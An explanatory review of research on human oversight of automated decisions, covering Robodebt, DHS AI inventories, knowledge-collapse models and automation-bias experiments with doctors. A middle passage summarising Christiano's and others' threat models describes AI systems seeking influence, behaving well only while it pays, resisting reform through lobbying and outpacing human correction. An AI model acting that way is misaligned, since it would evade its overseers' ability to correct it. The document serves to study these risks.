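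Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

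Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so officially only the pilot can have failed. A hospital could make the same mistake with a diagnostic AI by testing the software alone and assuming that the doctor will catch its errors.

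Misplaced blame also wastes information that could help fix the system. If the hospital disciplines the doctor who approved the software's wrong diagnosis but leaves the software unchanged, the next doctor will receive the same wrong diagnosis.

Blame does not always fall on the person nearest the machine. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident. Her evidence is a few well-known cases and mainly American news coverage, so it shows that crumple zones form but not how often. She accepts that people have to answer for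 machines, because machines cannot, but she objects that "human error" usually means the pilot's or technician's error rather than the designer's.

### The dispute over US agencies

In the United States, an agency can cite human review as a reason to apply fewer other safeguards. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets minimum rules for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. These agencies must assess the system's effects on privacy and civil rights, train the people who use it, let affected people appeal, and allow the public to comment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements. A system counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

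The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses several AI tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact. In its latest published inventory, the department classifies them as not high-impact on the ground that its staff do not rely fully on the output. Emily Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole in her opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026).

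Froude's clearest example is a surveillance tower at the border. Its software detects people, vehicles and animals, identifies which are probably people, and alerts border agents. DHS says the system is not high-impact because it "merely alerts" agents to the presence of something it was trained to detect. She answers that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

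She also argues more broadly that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it, because it has already shaped their thinking. This goes too far, since it would mean that almost any information an official reads could be a principal basis for what she does next. The tower example does not need such a strong claim. An agent who reaches the spot can see whether the software has mistaken a cow for a person, but he cannot check the places it never sent him, so the system alone determines where he looks.

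Under the SCHUFA test, this would be a question of fact. An investigator could count how often agents respond to an alert and how often they go somewhere without one. If alerts start nearly all their trips, the agents draw strongly on the system, whoever makes the final decision. An agency that classifies a tool as lower-impact because a person will catch its errors also doesn't have to offer the appeal that the memorandum otherwise requires, which removes another way of finding those errors.

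### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when people find an error and tell the government. The government used the scheme between 2015 and 2019 to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It was automated but was not AI, because it matched government records and applied a fixed arithmetical rule instead of learning from data. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

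Australia calculates these benefits from what a person earned in each fortnight they claimed for, but the tax office usually held only a total for the year or for a longer period of employment. The scheme compared that total with what the person had declared. If the two did not match and the person did not supply better records, the scheme made the simple error of dividing the total evenly across the fortnights.

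Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then gets no more shifts. For the other half, she claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight and truthfully declares no earnings. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 in a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
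| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$125 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$425 |

Averaging credits her with earnings of A$1,000 in fortnights when she earned nothing. Over 13 fortnights, it produces a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

Averaging income can also miss real debts. If another claimant receives the full benefit all year but earns an unreported A$300 in every second fortnight, she owes A$75 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$975. Her income averages A$150 a fortnight, the most she can earn without losing any benefit, so the calculation shows no debt.

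Before Robodebt, staff at the Department of Human Services investigated mismatches individually and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, the department sent letters asking people to confirm or correct the figures themselves, sometimes for work done years earlier. Anyone who missed the letter or no longer had their payslips could receive a debt based on averaged income. Some people paid because they assumed the government's figures must be right.

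In 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to cabinet did not disclose the need to change the law.

Appeals then produced the same warning. People challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. From March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, set aside debts based on averaging. He reasoned that an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and that the department had to prove a debt rather than make the claimant disprove it.

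These rulings did not change the scheme. The tribunal's first tier did not publish its decisions in welfare cases, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily learn of them. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which generally published its decisions, but did not. It applied each decision to the person who had won and kept averaging for everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated the debt as zero, and the court never ruled on the method.

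The government conceded only in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision, in a second Federal Court case, brought by Deanna Amato. When the court approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from roughly 433,000 people.

### What an appeal can reveal

Appeals by affected people are an unusual way of finding errors, because they come from someone who has a strong reason to look for them and often knows the facts directly. But appeals are a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 debt notices and 2,000 are wrong. If 2% of the people with wrong notices appeal, and 0.5% of the others do, the tribunal hears 80 appeals and upholds 40. The agency can truthfully report that fewer than 1% of its notices led to an appeal, and a critic can truthfully report that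 half of all appeals succeed, but no one could work out from either figure that 20% of the notices were wrong.

An agency can learn far more from the reasons for a ruling than from the count. If a tribunal finds that a clerk typed in the wrong salary, the ruling corrects one debt, but if it finds that averaging cannot prove a debt, the same reasoning applies to every debt that rests on averaging. Someone with authority over the scheme could therefore have stopped much of it by acting on the reasons in Carney's first decision.

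For this reason, the Royal Commission recommended a system for alerting senior government lawyers to tribunal decisions that raise important legal or policy issues. It also wanted the government to publish important first-tier decisions in welfare cases. For automated decisions more generally, it proposed giving affected people a clear way to seek review, publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and having a body monitor and audit their use.

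Both sides of the dispute over human review can find support in Robodebt. Defenders of human review can say that the government removed the staff who would have called an employer and found the mistake. Green's supporters can answer that the rule itself was wrong, and that staff who followed it would have produced the same debts. The scheme's first phase supports them, because the department's employees applied averaging before the online system was ready. But the case exposes a weakness in relying on a government to justify a system before using it. The government already had legal advice against the method, and officials left the problem out of the proposal to cabinet. The public review Green proposes might have exposed the omission if the public had seen the method and the legal advice as well as the expected savings.

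### The reply from defenders of human review

Defenders of human review can accept much of this and still want a person to review each case. The failures that Green describes often involve reviewers with little time, little information and no reward for disagreeing, so they do not show that review would fail under better conditions. Spatola, who warns that oversight can turn into "procedural theater", wants agencies to improve it rather than abandon it. They would check whether careful review is realistic under time pressure, test whether users still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and make sure that users can override it in practice. Experiments on reviewers, and on aids such as explanations or a second opinion, provide direct evidence of how much such changes can achieve.

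They can also say that institutional approval does not settle individual cases. An agency approves a system for a whole class of cases, before it knows who the applicants will be. It can establish that the system is accurate enough for most of them, but it cannot know that a particular applicant was in hospital when she missed her payment, so someone still has to hear her case, however good the approval process is.

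Green does not rule this out, since his proposal allows human oversight wherever an agency can show that it works. The remaining dispute is over agencies that lack this evidence. Green would keep them from using the algorithm until they have it. A defender of human review might reply that many agencies already use such systems, and that an imperfect reviewer is better for current claimants than none. That reply is stronger if the agency also tests its reviewers and keeps the right of appeal, and much weaker if, as with the DHS tools, the agency treats having reviewers as a reason to do without other safeguards.

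## The view that lost feedback can add up to catastrophe

Robodebt ended after claimants took the government to court. The court was independent of the scheme and did not rely on its arithmetic. Some researchers worry that courts, auditors, newspapers and voters could all come to depend on AI systems with similar flaws, leaving no independent check. Small errors could then accumulate until people can no longer control the institutions that govern them.

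Support for this view is uneven. Researchers have observed a few early steps, such as people asking fewer questions in public once they can ask a chatbot. Economists have modelled one way such steps could do lasting harm. The catastrophe itself is conjecture, supported more by reasoning than by data.

### When correction also depends on measures

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described one route to such an outcome in 2019, and *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) examined how it could become permanent. The argument starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade a man to vote for its candidate, because it can see which messages work. Helping him decide whether she deserves his vote is harder, because there is no score for how good the help was. Machine learning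 tries many options and keeps those that score well, so it makes persuading him much easier but is less useful for helping him decide.

Organisations therefore give AI systems measurable substitutes for what they want. Suppose a police force wants less crime and tells a system to reduce reported crime. The system lowers the figure by making the reporting form longer. The police chief notices that hospitals are treating as many assault victims as before, so she shortens the form and adds hospital admissions to the measure. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a time.

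As more of these systems interact, people can no longer work out what has gone wrong, so the chief needs an AI system to look for flaws in her measures. But she has to judge that system by something measurable too, such as how many of its warnings her staff confirm. That gives it no incentive to look for flaws her staff could not recognise, so the system meant to fix the original problem has the same problem. Large reforms would also meet resistance from the many systems whose scores they would lower. A system that maximises a company's profit, for example, would find lobbying against reform profitable.

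People may never all agree that something is wrong, because they would be getting richer for a while and the trouble would resemble ordinary lobbying or mismanagement. A country that slowed down could fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

Christiano also described a faster ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only while that is the best way to get it. Society could come to rely on so many AI systems that it could not recover if they failed together. A war or cyberattack might then push some of them into conditions outside their training, and their failures could set off others. He meant both endings to show what failure would look like, and he thought people would more likely than not avoid catastrophe.

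Clarke adds reasons why people might keep using a system even after they see the problem with it. For example, some American police departments use cheap predictive software that is biased against people of colour. A chief who gave it up might report more crime than her colleagues and damage her career. Companies that profit from such systems can lobby to keep them, and when the figures look good, it is unclear whether anything is wrong. These pressures delay correction, which becomes impossible only if society can no longer function without the systems or if the systems themselves resist change.

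Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, agreed with most of this in his reply to Clarke but questioned the policing example, because human officers are also biased and may cost more. He also doubted that AI would make institutions much harder to inspect. If AI systems replace individual workers and pass messages in ordinary language, an outsider might understand the organisation about as well as today.

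The step where the chief hands correction over to an AI system is also weak, because checking a flaw is often easier than finding it. She might never have thought to compare crime reports with hospital records, but once a system suggests it, she can look at the records herself. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if there are flaws that people cannot recognise even when someone points them out. Such flaws are plausible in a financial system run by thousands of interacting programs, but much less so in a single police force.

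### Institutions that no longer need people

Bad measures are only one way to lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because these institutions need them. People influence institutions openly by voting, striking or boycotting, but also simply by being necessary. A government that needs taxes, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep its population educated and reasonably content. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending about 70%, so companies depend on people as both workers and customers.

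This dependence also gives a government feedback that can correct its mistakes. A soldier can refuse an order, and an official can warn her minister that a policy is hurting people. If AI systems take over these jobs, the refusals and warnings may disappear. Even if each system does exactly what its owner asked, the government can become less dependent on its citizens. Elections may continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring the results.

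Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens take less part in politics. By contrast, the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and investing in these workers helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations.

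The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore outlast the dependence that helped to create them. But Norway's soldiers, judges and officials are still people, so its experience cannot show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income from the profits. This keeps people fed, but citizens lose their financial power over the government and become financially dependent on it. Companies can meanwhile spend their profits on influencing the state and public opinion.

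In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say over the future. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and the economy stops producing what they need to survive. Both outcomes depend on AI becoming able to replace people in nearly every important role, which has not happened. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to measure how far an institution has drifted, because there is no outside standard to compare it with. They suggest tracking quantities such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

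### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines one part of this worry with a mathematical model of what happens to a society's shared knowledge when AI gives everyone good personal advice. The paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer reviewed.

A programmer who traces a rare fault in her company's software learns how to repair it, and she also learns something about the software that could help other programmers. Her employer pays her only for the repair. In the model, all effort gives a person a *private signal* about her own case and adds a weak *public signal* to the general knowledge that her community passes on to the next generation. Her own contribution to that knowledge is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work.

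To make a good decision, a person has to estimate one general quantity and one that is specific to her case. Each estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. Knowing the case doesn't help without the general knowledge to interpret it, just as a list of symptoms doesn't help someone who knows nothing about diseases. In the strictest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are right.

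Precision is again the inverse of variance. Write X for the precision of general knowledge and C for what one generation's effort adds to it. The world also changes, which makes old knowledge less useful, so write D for the uncertainty that this change adds. The next generation's stock of knowledge then follows from

1 / X_next = 1 / (X + C) + D.

C depends on how hard each person works, how many people pool what they learn, and how much each unit of effort reveals. Effort is more rewarding when there is more general knowledge, because people can do more with what they learn about their own cases. If AI advice is accurate, people gain less from effort because they already know most of what they need. They then work less and add less to general knowledge, which gives the next generation less reason to work.

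People in this model combine the AI's advice with their own information perfectly, so none of them has automation bias. The advice makes each of them better off at the time but leaves later generations worse off. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore not solve the problem.

How far the stock falls depends on the *elasticity* of effort, ε, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the critical value is 4, above which a small stock disappears. When the stock X is very small, change in the world destroys about D × X² of it in each generation. The reward for effort is then proportional to the square root of X, so effort adds an amount proportional to X to the power ε/2. If ε is greater than 4, this amount shrinks faster than the losses as X falls.

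If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of general knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower when the AI is more accurate. If the elasticity is above 4, the stock can end up either high or at zero, depending on where it starts. As AI accuracy rises, the high level falls and the minimum starting stock needed to reach it rises, until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, every society in the model moves towards the *knowledge-collapse steady state*, in which people make no effort, general knowledge is zero, and good advice about individual cases is useless.

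An elasticity of 4 is a strong response. It means that if the reward for effort fell by 10%, people would cut their effort by about a third.

### One path, step by step

The following numbers illustrate the model and do not describe any real profession. Let the elasticity be 5 and D be 1/16. Before AI, general knowledge has a precision of 8. Each generation adds another 8, which makes 16, and change in the world reduces it to 8 again. People know their own cases with a precision of 1. To keep the sums simple, effort is a very small burden and adds almost nothing to that precision. The general estimate is then right 99.5% of the time and the case estimate 68% of the time, so about 68% of decisions succeed.

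An AI system now adds a precision of 1 to what each person knows about her case, and the case estimate is right 84% of the time. The reward for effort falls to 43% of its old value. Because the elasticity is 5, effort falls to 0.43⁵, or about 1.5%, of its old level. The first generation with AI adds 0.12 to general knowledge instead of 8, so the next generation inherits 1 / (1/8.12 + 1/16), which is about 5.4.

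| Generation | General knowledge X | General estimate right | Case estimate right | Decisions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last before AI | 8.0 | 99.5% | 68% | 68% |
| 1st with AI | 8.0 | 99.5% | 84% | 84% |
| 2nd | 5.4 | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 5th | 2.8 | 91% | 84% | 76% |
| 10th | 1.6 | 80% | 84% | 67% |
| 20th | 0.9 | 66% | 84% | 56% |

The first nine generations do better than people did before AI, and the tenth does slightly worse. An auditor who tested the AI's advice would find nothing wrong, because the advice is as accurate for the twentieth generation as for the first. To detect the decline, she would have to measure how often people's decisions succeed and compare that with a record from several generations earlier. In the model, a generation has no set length in years.

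A weaker AI system does better in the long run than the more accurate one. If it adds a precision of only 0.25, the case estimate is right 74% of the time. People still cut their effort, but general knowledge settles at about 4.9 and the success rate of decisions stays at about 72%. This is also better than having no AI.

Welfare in the model is the value of good decisions minus the cost of effort. More accurate advice raises welfare directly, but each improvement helps less once the advice is already good. Losing general knowledge does more harm when less of it remains. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how much people initially know about their cases, long-run welfare has a single peak and falls as accuracy rises beyond it. The peak may be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI advice lowers long-run welfare. These results also hold when the elasticity is below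 4, so less responsive effort prevents the sudden collapse but not the eventual decline.

### What the critics dispute

The basic model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this the model's weakest assumption and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures are now available to all biologists. AI can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so less effort produces more shared knowledge.

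Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption in two extensions. In one, better AI also pools human knowledge more effectively. General knowledge still disappears as accuracy grows without limit, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort. In the other, AI produces some general knowledge itself, such as mathematical proofs that a program can check. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but it can still get stuck at a low level, and more accurate personal advice lowers that level.

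The second extension holds the AI's own contribution to general knowledge fixed while its personal advice improves, but the same technical progress may improve both. Kallel and El Louadi allow for this in their simplified version of the model, where general knowledge can rise with AI accuracy if the AI's contribution is large enough. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out the experienced people in real societies whose main work is to preserve and pass on what others need to know. Everyone in the model learns only to solve her own problem. Robbins compares the missing people with grandmothers, who in every human population anthropologists have studied help raise children after they can no longer have their own. AI advice does not remove the experienced people's reason to work, because they were never working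 for the private reward it replaces.

This objection can make a large difference, depending on how much the experts contribute. Suppose that in the example above such experts add 1 unit of general knowledge per generation, an eighth of what everybody together added before AI. Even with the more accurate AI, the stock settles at about 3.7 and about 80% of decisions succeed, compared with 68% before AI. If the experts add only 0.1, the stock settles at about 1.4 and 64% succeed. It also matters whether anyone replaces these experts, because they learned by doing beginners' work that AI may take over. Robbins wants organisations to create senior posts for people who check AI output over long periods and turn the errors they find into new standards and training data.

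Kallel and El Louadi also stress that nobody has measured the elasticity the collapse depends on. It probably differs between professions. Doctors have to keep learning because of licensing rules and the risk of lawsuits, while someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work may stop as soon as the AI gives an answer. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that medical training makes effort less elastic. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times to see how their contributions to shared knowledge change. They warn that such a study would capture only the short-run response, while the model depends on the long-run one.

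Another test they propose is less convincing. They regard worsening AI advice as the model's most distinctive prediction, and would count it against the model if the advice stayed good. But in the basic model, as the example shows, the advice never gets worse; people become less able to use it.

The best direct evidence is about whether people share less of what they learn. According to Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less on topics ChatGPT covers well.

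This confirms one step in the model but not the collapse. The missing discussions may have moved to private chats and company documents, in which case the knowledge still exists. The move would still make mistakes harder to correct, because any reader can point out an error in a public answer but only one user sees a private chat.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics worried about printing and the telephone. Kallel and El Louadi think this record should make people less confident of any new warning about mental decline. But they also see a relevant difference, because earlier tools mainly stored or transmitted the results of thinking, whereas AI agents can do some of the thinking.

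Researchers also dispute the remedies. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator in their model could raise welfare by adding random noise to AI advice. The regulator would first withhold the advice until general knowledge recovered, then allow it up to the most beneficial level of accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi answer that no developer wants to make its product worse and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit. The policy also raises an ethical problem, because a hospital would knowingly give today's patients worse advice to benefit future ones.

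Better pooling of human knowledge avoids these difficulties, and in the model it always raises welfare. Public archives or professional bodies that check and publish what practitioners learn could provide it. But its effect is limited, because once a community is large, each doubling of the number of people who pool their knowledge raises the collapse threshold, measured in AI precision, by only about the same amount.

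### Whether competition and accidents would restore feedback

A broader objection is that people would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organising against it and sometimes changing course. The paper cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can choose not to walk through.

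This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and explain why they might fail. But they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be, so readers can't tell whether it would be enough. Jedlička doesn't conclude that the future is safe either. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause severe social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

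Competition can also expose errors. Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan apply to a bank, and its model wrongly refuses 500 of them. Those 500 try a second bank, whose model also refuses 5% of good applicants but errs independently of the first. The second bank lends to about 475 of them. These borrowers repay, the second bank earns money, and anyone who compares the two banks' records can see that the first was wrong to refuse them.

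If both banks license the same model, the second bank also refuses all 500, so the mistake stays hidden and no rival profits from correcting it. Sharing a model therefore makes the error both more harmful and harder to discover. Even a market with dozens of competing lenders can lack this feedback if they all use the same model.

A competitor would gain no advantage from repairing some of these losses. For example, a software firm that pays its programmers to write public explanations helps its rivals as much as itself. Competition can also push organisations towards the problem. Kulveit and colleagues, like Greenblatt and Stastny, expect firms and states that keep close human control to fall behind.

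People learn more from accidents when they can see them, trace their cause and still repair the damage. A bridge collapse usually meets all three conditions. But a decline in general knowledge is gradual, so no single event would prompt an inquiry. A failure that many institutions share may leave none of them able to help the others. If a government has replaced most of its officials and soldiers with AI systems, it may have nobody who could run the state without those systems.

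*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. On this account, a long period without disaster is weak evidence of safety, because the first visible accident may come after society has lost the ability to recover. Christiano made the related point that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to prepare for worse.

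Someone could use this reply to dismiss any amount of reassuring experience, so it is more useful when it leads to something people can check. A hospital can find out how long it could treat patients if its AI system failed tomorrow, and a regulator can count how many hospitals rely on the same supplier. A serious failure would probably stay local if the hospital could manage for a month and most others use different systems. But if it could manage for only an hour and nearly every other hospital would fail with it, the worry about irreversible failure deserves more weight, however well the system has worked so far.

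## Whether people notice when the AI is wrong, and what helps them

A reviewer who reliably caught an AI system's errors would keep most of the losses described so far from building up. Psychologists tested whether people do this long before today's AI. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked people to monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Those who also had a very reliable but not perfect computer aid did worse than those without it. They made *errors of omission*, missing events that the aid failed to announce, and *errors of commission*, following its recommendations even when the instruments, which were always correct, contradicted them.

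*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Three quarters did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made that mistake.

Some people never look at the evidence against the advice, while others look at it and trust the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call these weak and strong automation bias. A reminder to check the instruments may help a pilot who hasn't looked, but it does little for one who has seen the readings and trusts the computer more.

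### Doctors who received faulty advice

Several recent experiments repeat the engine-fire test with doctors and language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

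Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

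These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the planted errors did no harm on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors still named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. That would mean they often resisted the faulty advice or never read it, but their accuracy on those cases still fell by nearly 30 percentage points.

The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of a wrong recommendation with the missed benefit of a right one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so it did mislead them.

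Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
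|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But a real product that erred in 12 of 40 cases would soon lose its users' trust, and these readers had no time to learn how often the suggestions were wrong. Experience does not always protect against errors, either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

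Doctors catch many AI errors in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They usually spotted these, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, and the 6.5% includes only those that somebody recognised. Still, the model's mistakes arose naturally, so the trial is closer to ordinary work than one with planted errors.

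There is probably no general rate at which people notice AI errors, because the rate depends on how easily the reviewer can check the output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that deference rises as checking gets harder. A cardiologist with the scan report in front of her can see at once that the model has invented a finding, but a reviewer can catch a wrong mammogram rating only by reading the mammogram again.

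### Good advice that people ignore

People also make the opposite mistake, *under-reliance*, which means rejecting or discounting advice that is better than their own judgement. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors a language model and left others with their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had up to an hour for six cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had the model would have scored much higher if they had copied its answers.

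The doctors may have been stubborn, or they may not have known how to put a case to the model and so never saw its best advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) gave people the AI's prediction directly in an online fact-checking experiment and found that people still responded to it too little. They trace much of this to people overestimating how good their own evidence is. Spatola likewise found that advice from human experts moved people's decisions more than advice from an algorithm.

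Psychologists call one form of under-reliance *algorithm aversion*. After people see an algorithm make a mistake, they may avoid it even though it still does better than they do.

The fact-checking experiment also suggests how the same person can rely on AI both too much and too little. Reviewers choose how hard to look and how far to trust what they find, and they can get both wrong. People put in less effort of their own when the AI was confident, but gave their own opinion too much weight when they did form one.

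Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about whether X-rays show a fracture in 100 wrists and 100 spines. The AI is right about 80 of the wrists but only 30 of the spines. She sides with the AI half the time in each group, regardless of whether it is right.

| How often she sides with the AI | Wrists right | Spines right | Total right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time on both | 50 | 50 | 100 |
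| 30% of the time on both, after a general warning | 38 | 58 | 96 |
| Always on wrists, never on spines | 80 | 70 | 150 |

She relies on the AI too much for spines and too little for wrists. Overall, she sides with it 50% of the time, the same as the best policy in the table, so a manager who looked only at that rate would think she had found the right balance. A general warning to be more sceptical improves her work on spines but harms her work on wrists by a larger amount.

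An aid to reviewers should make them reject wrong advice more often without making them reject more of the right advice. A trial that plants errors in every recommendation can't test for this, because reviewers who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### Reliance that grows with use

Most of these experiments last about an hour, while a loan officer may work with the same system for years. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions for doing a task, only the answer, or both. Similarly, a credit system could tell a loan officer to compare the declared income with the last three payslips, or just tell her to refuse the loan.

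Formats that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. The harm appears only after a period in which everything seems to go well, so a bank that tried all three formats for a week and kept the fastest could choose the one that leaves its officers least able to notice a failure a year later.

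People may keep relying on AI even when they know they rely on it too much. INSEAD Knowledge describes a randomised study of chess students who trained on a platform with AI tips. For one group, the platform chose when to give tips. The other group could also click a button for help at any time. After 12 weeks, the students with the button had improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without it. Those with the button knew they were relying on the AI too much, yet they used it more and more. All the students were learners, so the study shows that skills failed to develop, not that existing skills faded.

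### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors use it to find and remove *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which this raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

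In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without AI after they have worked with it. Four Polish centres installed an AI system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

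| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

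Detection with the AI was no higher than it had been before the AI was introduced, but a hospital that compared only the last two rows of the table would conclude that the AI raised detection by about 3 points. If regular use weakens doctors' unaided work, a trial that tests the AI against those same doctors will overstate its benefit. Zhou thinks it is hard to argue that earlier trials did so without checking whether their comparison doctors had already used AI.

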